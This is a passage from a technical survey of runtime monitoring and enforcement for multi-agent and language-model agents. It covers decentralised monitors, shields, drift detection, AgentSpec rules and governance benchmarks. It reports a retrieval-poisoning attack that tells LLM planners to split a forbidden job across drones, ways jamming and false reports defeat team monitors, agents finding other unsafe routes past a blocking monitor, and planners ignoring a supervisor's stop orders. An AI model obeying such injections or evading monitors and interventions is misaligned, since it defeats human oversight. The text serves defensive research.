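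Kekatos and colleagues conclude that what the trace records matters as much as what the law language can express. They propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, the source of the information, an approval number, and the state before and after. None of their three attack benchmarks recorded times, so they could demonstrate laws such as "no export unless consent is less than 24 hours old" only on logs they had written themselves.

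### Events that nobody logged

When the trace omits a forbidden action, the monitor misses a violation, and when it omits a required approval that was given, the monitor reports a violation that did not happen. VIGIL can make both errors because it assumes that anything missing from the trace did not occur. In one run it misjudged, an agent called a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. The trace contained the call to the script but none of the steps inside it.

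If a history that breaks a rule and one that obeys it leave identical records, no monitor that has only those records can tell them apart. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* proves this and demonstrates it with an agent that needs approval for each incident before it sends a report. With complete records, the monitoring system blocked all six improper reports and allowed both proper ones. When the researcher removed the incident numbers, the system accepted an approval for one incident as permission to report another. When the approvals were missing, it blocked both proper reports. The agent's own claim that it has approval cannot replace the missing records, because the claim may be false.

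Sometimes a monitor can infer a hidden event from its effects. Suppose an agent sends a status signal every second, and an internal fault leaves no record. If the fault always makes the agent skip a signal, or always changes the signals within two seconds, a monitor programmed to look for that change can detect the fault promptly. If the signals always change eventually but with no time limit, the monitor will detect the fault at some point, but until then normal signals do not rule it out. Bollig calls all these systems diagnosable, because an observer eventually detects every fault. If the signals stay exactly the same after the fault, the system is not diagnosable, and the developers have to add a control point that records the fault itself.

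## Detecting violations that no single agent can see

A monitor can check the creation law only by combining B's events with C's. The simplest way is to send every event to one central monitor. Chopinaud and colleagues wanted to avoid that, so SCAAR divides the law between the agents it concerns.

### Splitting a law between two agents

SCAAR first generates one Petri net for the whole law, as it would for a law about a single agent. It then distributes the net's places and transitions over the control parts of B and C, which send each other tokens as messages.

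In a simplified net for the creation law, B's control part contains the place "free", which holds a token when a C is free. An inhibitor arc from this place blocks the transition "create". C's control part contains the transition "become free", which puts a token in "free". When C finishes a problem, three things happen:

1. C's control part sends the token to B's control part, and C's program pauses.
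2. B's control part receives the token and sends back an acknowledgement.
3. When the acknowledgement arrives, C's control part fires the transition and C's program continues.

If B now tries to create another C, "create" cannot fire and B's control part reports a violation. C must also report when it becomes busy again so that B's control part can remove the token.

Suppose each message takes half a second and C finishes a problem at noon. B's control part learns of this at 12:00:00.5, and C continues at 12:00:01. If B creates an agent at 12:00:00.3, B's control part reports nothing, because "free" is still empty. C's pause therefore doesn't make the message arrive sooner or stop B from acting before it arrives.

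The pause keeps the messages in order. Without it, C might start another problem at 12:00:00.1 and send a "busy" message that takes only a tenth of a second, so that B's control part receives "busy" before "free". It would find no token to remove, then add one when "free" arrived. From then on it would treat a busy C as free and flag creations that the law permits. With the pause, C cannot start its next problem until B's control part has recorded that C is free.

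This delays every change of state by a round trip. If C needs ten seconds per problem and pauses for one second when it becomes free and another when it becomes busy, it spends a sixth of its time waiting.

A crash of B is worse, because the acknowledgement never comes and C waits forever. All other Cs that finish their work also wait forever, even if a second B could have used them. Chopinaud and colleagues, who call their scheme "a first solution", describe no time limit for the wait. A time limit would let C continue, but its control part could not determine whether the token was lost, the acknowledgement was lost, or B was merely slow. The developer would have to either let an agent stop whenever its partner doesn't respond or let it sometimes work unchecked.

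### Passing on the undecided part of a law

Monitors can also send each other formulas. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, give the example of a car that warns its passengers when someone is not wearing a seat belt. A central monitor would need constant readings from every seat, which would travel over the same network as the car's urgent signals.

In this method, every monitor starts with the whole law and rewrites it after each step to keep only what remains to be obeyed. When the law mentions something that a monitor cannot observe, the monitor replaces it with a condition about the past and sends the formula to a monitor that can check that condition. Each monitor keeps a short history so that it can check these conditions.

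Take the creation law, G(create → ¬free), and suppose that B creates an agent at step 0 while a C is free. B's monitor rewrites the law as

¬(free, one step ago) ∧ G(create → ¬free)

The left part is what remains to be checked for step 0, and the right part is the law for all later steps. C's monitor receives this formula at step 1, finds in its history that C was free at step 0, and reports a violation. Meanwhile, C's monitor has sent B's monitor the matching check for "create", so both reach the same verdict. If B had created nothing at step 0, its monitor could have decided that step on its own and would have sent nothing.

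With more monitors, a formula may have to pass through several of them. Bauer and Falcone prove that n monitors reach a verdict at most n steps later than a central monitor that sees everything would. They also prove that a monitor never reports a violation that has not occurred.

They simulated three monitors on 1,000 formulas for each of nine common kinds of law. The table gives averages for four of these.

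| Kind of law | Messages, central monitor | Messages, decentralised | Extra steps before a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something always holds | 291 | 11 | 0.63 |
| Something never happens | 469 | 38 | 0.55 |
| One event must follow another | 1,909 | 360 | 0.26 |
| A chain of such responses | 1,744 | 378 | 0.34 |

Across all nine kinds, the decentralised monitors sent between 4% and 22% as many messages as the central design. The comparison somewhat favours the decentralised monitors, because all three components in the central design sent a message at every step, even if nothing had changed. The researchers also counted messages rather than bytes, and a formula can be much longer than a sensor reading.

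The method assumes that all monitors move from step to step together and that every message arrives by the next step. Some networks in cars and aircraft work like this, but the internet does not. A monitor also keeps no copy of the formula it sends, so a lost message could leave that formula unresolved.

### Deciding which agents need a shared monitor

If some agents share a monitor, the monitors may not need to exchange messages. *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon* (Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi, 2017) presents an algorithm that works out which agents have to share one. Its input is a protocol that describes the permitted sequences of messages, much like the session types in Ancona and Mascardi's earlier work.

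In one example, Alice and Carol are writing a paper with their colleague Bob and their supervisor Dave. If the experiments go well, Alice asks Dave for a meeting. Otherwise, Carol asks Bob for one. The protocol allows only one of these two messages. Suppose each person has a separate monitor, and Alice and Carol both send their messages. None of the four monitors detects a violation, although the two messages together break the protocol.

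DecAMon searches the protocol for pairs of events that have no agent in common and that either exclude each other or must happen in a certain order. Ferrando and colleagues call such a pair a critical point. For each critical point, an agent from one event has to share a monitor with an agent from the other. In the example, Alice can share a monitor with Carol or Bob, or Dave can share one with either of them. Any of these four pairings is enough, and the other two agents can keep their own monitors. The group monitors then detect exactly the violations that a central monitor would.

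When two events share an agent, that agent's monitor can compare them. If Alice sent both kinds of invitation, for instance, her monitor would detect that she had sent two. A developer who is free to change the protocol can therefore make it easier to monitor by giving such choices to one agent.

No single agent is involved in both of the events that the creation law covers, because only C is involved in becoming free and only B in creating an agent. By DecAMon's reasoning, B and C need a shared monitor. SCAAR keeps their control parts separate, but needs tokens and pauses to do so.

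Asynchronous messages create more critical points. If a protocol treats sending and receiving as separate events, each event involves only one agent, so the two agents need a shared monitor just to check that the message was sent before it arrived. If every agent exchanges messages with many others, the groups that share a monitor can merge until one monitor covers the whole system.

### A budget shared by a team of robots

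In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) tested joint monitoring on simulated robot teams. Some of them also ran the tests of approval laws in the previous section. In the main scenario, three drones and a ground vehicle are on a reconnaissance mission, and a language model plans each robot's tasks. An attacker plants a note among the documents that the robots retrieve, instructing the planners to divide a forbidden job among the team so that each robot's share looks permissible.

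In one case, each robot has a limit of 500 bytes and the team has a limit of 900, but the robots transmit 1,200 bytes in total.

| Robots sharing the job | Bytes per robot | Local monitors | Team monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | Violation | Violation |
| 3 | 400 | No violation | Violation |
| 4 | 300 | No violation | Violation |
| 6 | 200 | No violation | Violation |

If two robots send 1,200 bytes between them, at least one must send 600 or more, so a local monitor detects the violation however they divide the job. Three robots can send the same amount while each stays below 500, and then a monitor can detect the violation only from the total. Lowering the local limit would have the same drawback as lowering the rate limit for each A in the backlog example.

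The team monitor depends on reports from every robot. Suppose four robots send 300 bytes each and the attacker jams one robot's connection. The monitor receives reports of only 900 bytes, which is within the limit, although the true total of 1,200 bytes is not. If it only adds up what it receives, it will wrongly report that the team has obeyed the law.

Kekatos and colleagues give every verdict two ratings. The first is "violation", "no violation" or "unknown", and the second describes the evidence as sound, degraded, incomplete or unavailable. Unless the evidence is sound, "no violation" becomes "unknown". Here, "unknown" means that events may have happened without the monitor receiving them, whereas the verdict "not yet known" concerns events that have not happened yet.

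When a law limits a total, a verdict of "violation" can stand even if reports are missing, because a missing report can only lower the total. If six robots send 200 bytes each and one report is lost, the remaining 1,000 bytes still prove a violation of any limit below 1,000 bytes. Kekatos and colleagues apply the same argument to a law against entering a zone without authorisation, but it does not quite work there, because a permitted entry looks like a violation if the record of the authorisation is lost. For such laws, a missing report should make both "violation" and "no violation" uncertain.

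The design includes two ways to detect missing evidence. Reports are numbered, so a gap in the sequence shows that a report was lost. A clock at the mission's base ticks once a second whether or not any robot is transmitting, so the monitor can measure how long a robot has been silent.

Someone has to choose how long a silence must last before it triggers a warning. In 300 simulated missions with irregular connections, a two-second limit produced about 2.9 false warnings per mission. A five-second limit produced about 0.5 and detected jamming in about four seconds. A ten-second limit produced none, but detection took about nine seconds.

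### False all-clears and trust

Kekatos and colleagues ran four kinds of attack under three conditions: no fault, one lost report and one jammed robot. The attacks broke six team laws under each condition, for 18 violations in all. The researchers compared local monitors, a central monitor that used whatever reports arrived ("best-effort"), and the full design.

| Monitoring | False all-clears (of 18) |
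|---|---|
| Local monitors only | 18 |
| Best-effort central monitor | 9 |
| Full design | 0 |

The local monitors' score is a result of the counting method, because they had no team laws to check and the researchers counted the absence of an alert as a finding of no violation. Comparing the other two is more informative.

In the main attack, the full design and the central monitor both found six of the nine violations. For the other three, the central monitor reported "no violation", while the full design reported "unknown". That can make a large difference to the person in charge, who can respond to an "unknown" by pausing the mission or sending another robot to look. When the researchers switched off the check for gaps in the numbering, a lost report again led to a false all-clear, and jamming did the same when the clock was removed.

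Reports took a median of 3.7 milliseconds to reach the team monitor, and 42 milliseconds when the connection dropped 10% of messages and they had to be resent. All 1,000 test messages arrived.

The zero depends on the assumptions that the attacker cannot impersonate a robot or tamper with the monitor, and that a misled planner cannot falsify its robot's reports. The attacker can still mislead the planners, delay or delete reports, and jam robots. A report lost before the system stores it may leave no trace.

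In an additional experiment, the robots falsely reported sending 800 bytes in total when they had sent 1,200, and a monitor that relied on these reports found no violation. An independent radio receiver measured the true total, which revealed that the reports were false. When an attacker also jammed the receiver, the verdict became "unknown". The design can therefore cope with false reports if there is a second source of evidence, which many systems of software agents will not have.

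An attacker could also spread a forbidden job over several missions, because the monitor adds up events only within a single mission. The "unknown" verdict is useful only if it is fairly rare, and a team that often loses contact could spend much of its time without a usable verdict. Kekatos and colleagues describe their tests as controlled experiments on the design, with known correct answers, and caution against reading the 0% and 100% figures as accuracy in the field.

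### Guessing what happened in a gap

Monitors can try to infer a missing event instead of reporting "unknown". In *Exploiting Probabilistic Trace Expressions for Decentralized Runtime Verification with Gaps*, Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2022) have each monitor list the events that its part of the protocol allowed at that point. The monitors then compare their lists.

Suppose one monitor has narrowed the missing event to e₁ or e₂, and another has narrowed it to e₂ or e₃. The first monitor then observes an event that the protocol allows only after e₂. It rules out e₁ and informs the other monitor, which rules out e₃. Both then assume that e₂ happened and continue. If several possibilities remain, the monitors use probabilities from the protocol to estimate the probability that the agents obeyed it.

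The weakness is that, when filling a gap, the monitors consider only events that the protocol allows. Suppose agents may send only message *a*. If an agent sends *b* and the monitor misses it, the monitor fills the gap with *a*. If every later message is *a*, nobody discovers the violation. This may be acceptable when gaps are accidental, but an attacker who can create a gap can hide a forbidden message in it.

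All the monitors must also be informed of a gap at the same time, which requires a shared clock. Ancona and colleagues call this a serious limitation.

### Behaviour that no law describes

All these methods need someone to write a law or protocol first. Tarapore, Christensen and colleagues (2013) tried to avoid this requirement in *Abnormality Detection in Multiagent Systems Inspired by the Adaptive Immune System*. In their simulations, 20 mobile agents look for members of the group that behave differently from the rest, without being told what normal behaviour is.

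Six yes-or-no features describe each agent's recent behaviour, such as whether it has had close neighbours and whether it has moved far. Each agent feeds the features of its ten nearest neighbours into a model of the immune system, which has effector cells that attack and regulatory cells that restrain them. When a behaviour is common, regulatory cells come to dominate and the agent tolerates it, but when it is rare, effector cells dominate and the agent classifies it as abnormal. Neighbours also exchange some of their simulated cells, so what one agent has observed can influence how others classify behaviour. The group treats an agent as abnormal if most of its ten nearest neighbours classify it that way.

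Tarapore and colleagues first had all 20 agents behave the same way, by gathering, spreading out, flocking or following a moving landmark. In 79 of 80 runs, the group tolerated its members more than 97% of the time on average. The researchers then made one agent faulty, so that it moved in a straight line, wandered at random, circled or stopped. In 14 of the 16 combinations of normal and faulty behaviour, the group detected the faulty agent more than half the time in the median run.

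Those thresholds still allow many false alarms. If the group wrongly flags each of 19 healthy agents 3% of the time, an average of 0.57 healthy agents are under suspicion at any moment. If it detects the one faulty agent half the time, the average for faulty agents is 0.5. At these limits, an alarm would be slightly more likely to concern a healthy agent than the faulty one. Many runs did better than these limits.

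The errors had understandable causes. In one run, the main group classified two healthy agents as abnormal because they had formed a small cluster away from it, which was unusual but not a fault. The group also often overlooked a faulty agent that moved in a straight line among flocking agents, because healthy agents flocked along with it and it no longer stood out.

This second kind of error matters most for collective failures, in which every agent may behave exactly like its neighbours. When all 20 agents switched from gathering to spreading out halfway through a run, the group accepted the new behaviour, as intended, since healthy agents may have good reasons to change. But the group would presumably also accept a harmful change if everyone made it together. In the backlog example, two A agents that each send one message per second look normal to each other, but a law about the length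 of B's queue can still detect the backlog.

### Watching for drift

Another approach is to measure the whole system and look for lasting changes. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) uses this approach to trace "emergent norms", persistent patterns such as hoarding or collusion that nobody programmed into the agents. Designers have to declare the norms and choose a measurement for each, such as the inequality of the agents' rewards or the length of a queue, so the method doesn't discover harms by itself.

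The method keeps a running score S for each measurement Z. After every step, it updates the score:

S ← max(0, S + Z − μ − δ)

Here μ is the normal value and δ is an allowance for small fluctuations. The detector raises an alarm when the score S exceeds a threshold. Suppose B's queue normally holds 10 messages, the allowance is 2 and the threshold is 20. A queue of 17 adds 5 to the score at each step, so the detector raises an alarm at the fifth step. A single reading of 25 adds only 13, and the score falls once the queue is back to normal.

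Such a detector can respond to a small but lasting change that never crosses a fixed limit, but it can also raise an alarm when the change is harmless. If the queue was already far too long when the developers measured its normal value, the detector will treat that length as normal. The threshold also rises when alarms are more frequent than the designer wants, so a harm that keeps causing alarms can make the detector less sensitive.

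After an alarm, the method looks for the agents responsible. It links two events if the earlier one helps to predict the later one, and follows these links back to the agents' actions. A chain of k links has a weight of 0.8ᵏ. If one link connects an agent's action to the harm and three links connect another agent's action to it, the chains have weights of 0.8 and 0.512, so the agents receive 61% and 39% of the responsibility. Because prediction is not the same as causation, two agents that react to the same outside event may seem to influence each other.

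Alqithami tested the method in two simulated games about sharing a resource and contributing to a common fund. Some runs included agents that began to misbehave at step 200. The median delay before an alarm was 71 steps, and in a quarter of cases it was more than 177. When 10% of the agents were misbehaving and the method produced a ranking, the agent ranked as most responsible was one of them 97% of the time.

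The resource game also allows a comparison with an explicit law, a rule against greedy requests. The table shows the share of interactions that broke this rule when no agent had been set to misbehave.

| Agents | Ordinary learning agents | With drift detection and correction | With the rule enforced directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0% | 41.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 75.4% | 62.6% | 0% |
| 100 | 70.6% | 63.4% | 0% |

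The zeros are guaranteed because the software reduced every greedy request to the allowed amount. The middle column depends on both how well the method detected the problem and how well it corrected the agents. Even so, the difference is large, and direct enforcement also gave the group slightly higher total rewards. When people can state a rule this precisely, they should check it directly.

Detectors of unusual behaviour are more useful when nobody can state the rule yet. Tarapore and colleagues suggest running application-specific tests on every agent that the group flags. Someone would still have to decide what counts as passing, but they would have an example of the suspicious behaviour to work from.

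## Correcting behaviour once a violation is detected or predicted

Suppose a law forbids B from creating a new C while another C is free, and the control point reports that B is about to do so. The runtime can stop B, drop the command, carry out a different one, or make the whole group reorganise. Corrections that can change more of the system can enforce more laws, but their designers have to know more about the system.

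### Stopping a run and editing it

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that a monitor whose only power is to halt the run can enforce only safety laws. Such a monitor checks each step before it takes effect, then either lets it through or ends the run.

To enforce a law, the monitor must halt every run that would break it and leave every lawful run alone. It can base this decision only on the steps so far, so if it halts one run at some point, it also halts every other run that began the same way. None of those runs can be lawful, since the monitor must leave lawful runs alone. Every violation therefore has a point after which no later step can repair it, so the law is a safety law. Violations of "B eventually answers every request" have no such point, and halting B would not produce an answer anyway.

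Monitors cannot enforce some safety laws either. A monitor can detect that B has missed the five-second limit on answers, but it cannot stop time from passing. If it halts B after 4.9 seconds, the user never gets an answer.

In 2005 Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described stronger monitors, which they called edit automata. An edit automaton can suppress an action and let the run continue, and it can insert an action that the agent did not take. Its output must always obey the law, and it must leave lawful runs essentially unchanged. Without the requirement to preserve lawful runs, a monitor could suppress everything the agent does and insert some harmless routine.

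A monitor that can both suppress and insert actions can hold an action back until it has confirmed that the action is lawful. Suppose B must follow every creation with an entry in a register, and B issues the command to create a C. A monitor that can only halt B may stop a run in which B was about to write the entry, but if it lets the command through, B may never write it. An edit automaton suppresses the command, waits for the entry, and then inserts both in the right order. If B never writes the entry, the C is never created. Edit automata can therefore enforce some laws that are not safety laws.

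The method assumes that B can continue without the new agent C. If B needs C's address to write the entry, B waits for C to be created while the monitor waits for the entry, so neither can proceed. Physical actions often cannot be delayed, since a robot that brakes two seconds late may not stop in time.

Insertion can also satisfy a law in an unwanted way. For example, a monitor could send the user "no answer yet" after 4.9 seconds. Whether that obeys the five-second law depends on what the customer meant by an answer.

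### Keeping a simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for control systems that engineers wanted to upgrade without risking an accident. It combines a complicated controller that performs well but that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a rule for switching between them.

A state is recoverable if the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there. The complicated controller stays in control only while its next action cannot take the system out of the recoverable states.

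For example, a warehouse robot that drives at up to 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop from full speed. If the rule runs ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. The rule therefore has to hand over to the simple controller, which just brakes, as soon as an obstacle is less than 2.2 metres away. At that point the complicated controller has not yet made an error, and it might have braked by itself. Simplex therefore causes some unnecessary braking, but it lets developers leave the complicated controller unverified and concentrate their proofs on the rule and the simple controller.

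*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes a related method that simulates one step of a learned policy. The agent takes the step if the resulting state is recoverable, and otherwise follows a backup policy. The simulation is reliable only if the environment is deterministic. In a group, often only some agents need to switch to the backup policy, and an existing version of the method searches for a small enough subset. A central component does this search, so the method does not scale well.

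Braking is a good fallback for a warehouse robot because the robot is safe when it stands still. A drone in flight doesn't have this option, and a software agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records may leave the records in a worse state than if it had finished.

### Shields

A shield also replaces unsafe actions, but software derives it automatically from a law and a model of the system. Shields are popular in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries out actions and learns from rewards which ones work. Without protection, the agent has to experience collisions to learn to avoid them. Koenighofer (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes pre-shielding, which gives the agent only safe actions to choose from, from post-shielding, which checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

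ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended post-shielding to several agents. Their method has four steps:

1. The developers write a coarse model of the environment, which has to cover only what matters for the law.
2. Software translates the law from temporal logic into an automaton and combines it with the model.
3. The software marks every state that breaks the law as losing. It then marks every state from which no joint action is sure to avoid the losing states, and repeats this until it finds no more.
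4. At runtime, the shield lets a joint action through if it avoids the losing states. If not, the shield substitutes one that does and changes as few agents' actions as possible. Each agent whose action it changes receives a penalty, so that the agent can learn.

The third step makes the shield account for future violations. For example, a car that is too close to a wall to stop is in a losing state even though it has not hit anything yet.

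In their small example, two agents move along a row of six cells. Blue is in cell 3 and Orange in cell 4, and each can move left, stay or move right. They collide if they end up in the same cell or try to swap places.

| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue moves left | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Blue stays | Collision | Safe | Safe |
| Blue moves right | Collision | Collision | Safe |

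If Blue chooses to stay and Orange to move left, the shield makes Orange stay too and gives it a penalty of 1 point. The model behind this shield contains only the distance between the agents and the effect of their moves, so the agents still have to learn where the rewards are.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested their shields on four grid maps, each with two agents that had to reach their targets. The agents learned with a method in which they consider each other only when they might conflict, and the table shows averages after 1,000 training episodes. Both kinds of shield reduced collisions to zero on every map.

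| Map | Collisions, no shield | Steps, no shield | Steps, central shield | Steps, factored shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

On three of the maps, the agents also reached their targets faster with a central shield, perhaps because it removed actions that disrupt learning. But the computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and on these maps the researchers could not compute one for more than two agents.

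Factored shields divide the map instead. In the row of six cells, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. To move from cell 4 to cell 3, Orange requests to leave one shield and join the other, and both shields must allow the move. If Blue is staying in cell 3, the shield there blocks it. These border checks can delay agents. In two tasks with four agents, factored shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes, while unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. In the task with more collisions, the unshielded agents earned higher rewards.

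### Shields without a central component

Factored shields still need a component that coordinates them and receives the agents' chosen actions. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives each agent its own shield. The method starts from a joint action known to be safe and adds an action to an agent's list only if every combination of actions from the agents' lists stays safe.

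In the example, one can start with both agents staying. Blue may also move left, and Orange may also move right, because all four combinations are safe. Blue may not move right, because Orange might stay. The agents can now choose without consulting each other, but they lose two of the six safe joint actions, both moving left and both moving right, which a central shield would allow. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that decentralised shields are generally stricter for this reason. It proposes certifying several divisions of permissions in advance and letting the agents learn which to use.

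In several of the tasks that Melcer and colleagues tried, agents with decentralised shields performed about as well as agents with a central one, despite the lost actions. In a poster, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in grid worlds during training or evaluation, compared with thousands during training without a shield. The same three researchers address the method's assumptions in two other papers. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024) covers agents that do not all observe the same information, and *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers cases where the developers have neither a model nor a written law.

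Brorholt and colleagues use promises between agents. In their example, each driver in a line of cars is an agent that observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. Every distance must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. No shield can keep a middle car's distance to the car in front within these limits, because the middle car cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, and after a collision it can no longer control that distance.

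The solution is to design each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it. The rear car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumption. That shield guarantees that the rear car will not hit the car ahead, which is what the next car's shield assumes, and so on up the line. The guarantees have to run in one direction, because if two agents each guaranteed to behave safely only if the other did, both could behave unsafely without violating either guarantee.

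This makes the computation much faster. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues gave up on computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum distance reduced to 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute, compared with 3 seconds for separate shields. A separate shield for the full 200 metres took 6.5 seconds, and every agent in a line of ten cars could use a copy of it. The cars don't communicate while driving. People still have to find suitable promises, a task Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

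Like proofs, these guarantees depend on the model being accurate. If the road is icy and the cars brake more slowly than the model assumes, the shield will permit distances that are too short.

### Restoring the group

When a violation can be tolerated for a while, it may be enough to repair the group afterwards. *Model-driven Synthesis of Monitoring Infrastructure for Reliable Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Eberhardinger, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2013) uses the restore-invariant approach, a method from the University of Augsburg. Designers define a "corridor" of acceptable states through a set of constraints. While the system stays in the corridor, the agents organise themselves freely. When it leaves, the agents involved in the repair enter a quiescent state, in which they perform no critical actions, and the system reconfigures itself until all constraints hold again.

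Breaking any one constraint takes the system out of the corridor, so separate observers can each check their own constraint without a view of the whole system. Designers can also add soft constraints, whose violation signals that the system is approaching the corridor's edge. For example, if x must never exceed 15, a soft limit could be set at 10. Agents respond to a soft violation in the background while they keep working.

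The backlog at B, which grew by 30 messages a minute, would suit this approach. With a soft limit of 30 messages and a hard limit of 60, the warning comes after one minute, and a controller can tell each A to send only 0.75 messages per second. If nothing is done and the queue passes 60 after two minutes, lowering the rate would only keep the queue at its current length, so both A agents have to pause. B handles 1.5 messages per second, so after 20 seconds the queue is back to 30 and they can resume at the lower rate. One controller makes this decision for both agents, because separate corrections by each A could conflict.

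As with SCAAR, software automates only the detection. Eberhardinger and colleagues generate the observers from the written constraints, but engineers have to program the controller that decides how to reorganise.

### Preventing violations or punishing them

A shield makes violations impossible, at least within its model. Human law mostly leaves people able to break it and punishes those who get caught. Researchers who study norms for agents call the preventive approach regimentation and contrast it with sanctions, such as fines, a worse reputation or exclusion from the group.

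Sanctions deter an agent that takes them into account. Suppose agent A gains 5 points by illegally sending agent B an extra message, the fine is 20 points, and the monitor detects one violation in five. The expected fine is 4 points, so if A maximises its points, it will break the law. Raising the fine to 30 points makes the expected fine 6 points, so A will obey.

Larger penalties can have side effects. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues gradually raised the penalty for collisions to see whether unshielded agents would learn to avoid them entirely. Agents that learned independently still collided and took many more steps to reach their targets. On two of the four maps, they stopped trying to reach the targets, because agents that stay still rarely collide. The learning method that handles conflicts separately needed only a low penalty to avoid most collisions, but it did not reliably eliminate them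 either.

Regimentation is the better choice when one violation would do irreversible harm, the law is precise, and the designers control the agent's actions. However, it also blocks justified violations. For example, a robot that physically cannot enter a restricted area cannot go there to get out of a person's way, unless the designers thought of that exception. Sanctions still allow the agent to break a law when it has good reason to, and someone can waive the penalty afterwards. They are also often the only option in open systems, because a marketplace operator cannot install a shield in another company's agent, although it can refuse that agent's messages.

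This scheme does not suit language-model agents well. The model usually stays the same while the agent works, so a fine does not affect its behaviour unless the fine appears in its input, and even then it may have no effect. Removing the agent's access to a tool is more dependable, but that is regimentation of everything the agent does afterwards.

### Rules for language-model agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language in which users write rules for such agents. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. For example, a user may be happy for an agent to send money to her son Bob, but not to a new colleague with the same name. The rule is:

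- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
- Enforce: ask the user.

AgentSpec can respond by stopping the agent, asking the user, carrying out an action that the rule specifies, or telling the model which rule it was about to break and letting it choose another action. Only the last response uses the agent's own reasoning, which is how Chopinaud hoped regulation would work.

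Wang and colleagues first tested rules they had written by hand from descriptions of the hazards. In one test, they gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases. In 58 of these, all from two categories, the code did not contain the fault the instructions asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91%. Most of the misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of the 333 run because they were harmless.

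In a simulated household, a robot without AgentSpec carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, with success rates of up to 79%. With AgentSpec, it carried out none. A single rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that should not get wet, covered 96 hazardous scenarios. The share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. A car using AgentSpec obeyed the traffic rules in all eight driving scenarios.

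These results show that people can write effective rules for hazards they already know. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote were less reliable, catching 87.26% of the risky code and preventing violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, their precision was 95.56%, but they found only 70.96% of the hazards. One of o1's rules banned all pouring, including onto a houseplant. Another made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted distances smoothly. Newer models may well write better rules.

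Checking the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for the programming agent, whose tasks averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose tasks averaged 9.82 seconds. The responses can take far longer, especially if the agent has to wait for a person.

Because AgentSpec checks one proposed action at a time, it is weaker on laws about sequences of actions, as the comparison with VIGIL showed. Blocking individual actions can also fail to make the whole task safe. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe ways to reach the same goal.

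The difference from the household results probably comes from the tasks. A robot told to pour water over a laptop should refuse and can then stop, but a customer-service agent with a legitimate request still has to find a permitted way to fulfil it. Dantas and colleagues warn that the τ-bench result comes from a single, unreplicated study.

### What a governed robot gives up

*EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark by Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), measures whether robots stay within their permissions, react to changed conditions and obey people who intervene. The researchers ran four systems through 125 scenarios in simulated homes. One was a planner with a filter that checks permissions, software versions and changes in the environment. The other three, which had no filter, were a planner that only pursued the task and imitations of two well-known designs, SayCan and Code as Policies.

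The system with the filter scored 0.94 out of 1 on governance, while the others scored between 0.58 and 0.72. But it completed only 69.6% of its tasks, compared with 88.0% to 89.6% for the others.

| What happens during the task | With filter, tasks completed | Task-only planner, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Some actions are off limits | 84% | 100% |
| Conditions deteriorate | 88% | 100% |
| Actions fail | 44% | 48% |
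| A software upgrade changes permissions | 80% | 100% |
| A person intervenes | 52% | 100% |

The last row accounts for nearly half of the 20-point gap. In those scenarios a supervisor told the robot to stop, changed its instructions or ended part of the job. The task-only planner carried on without detecting these interventions and received full marks for completion. A robot that obeys an order to stop has not failed in any way its owner would care about, so the gap overstates how much the filter hurts performance. The losses in the other rows may be more genuine, although about a fifth of the scenarios contained a dilemma in which no action satisfied every rule.

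Qin and colleagues wrote the permission tables that define correct behaviour, and the filter checks much the same things that the benchmark measures, so its high score is unsurprising. They did not test teams of robots.

### Gates that did not help

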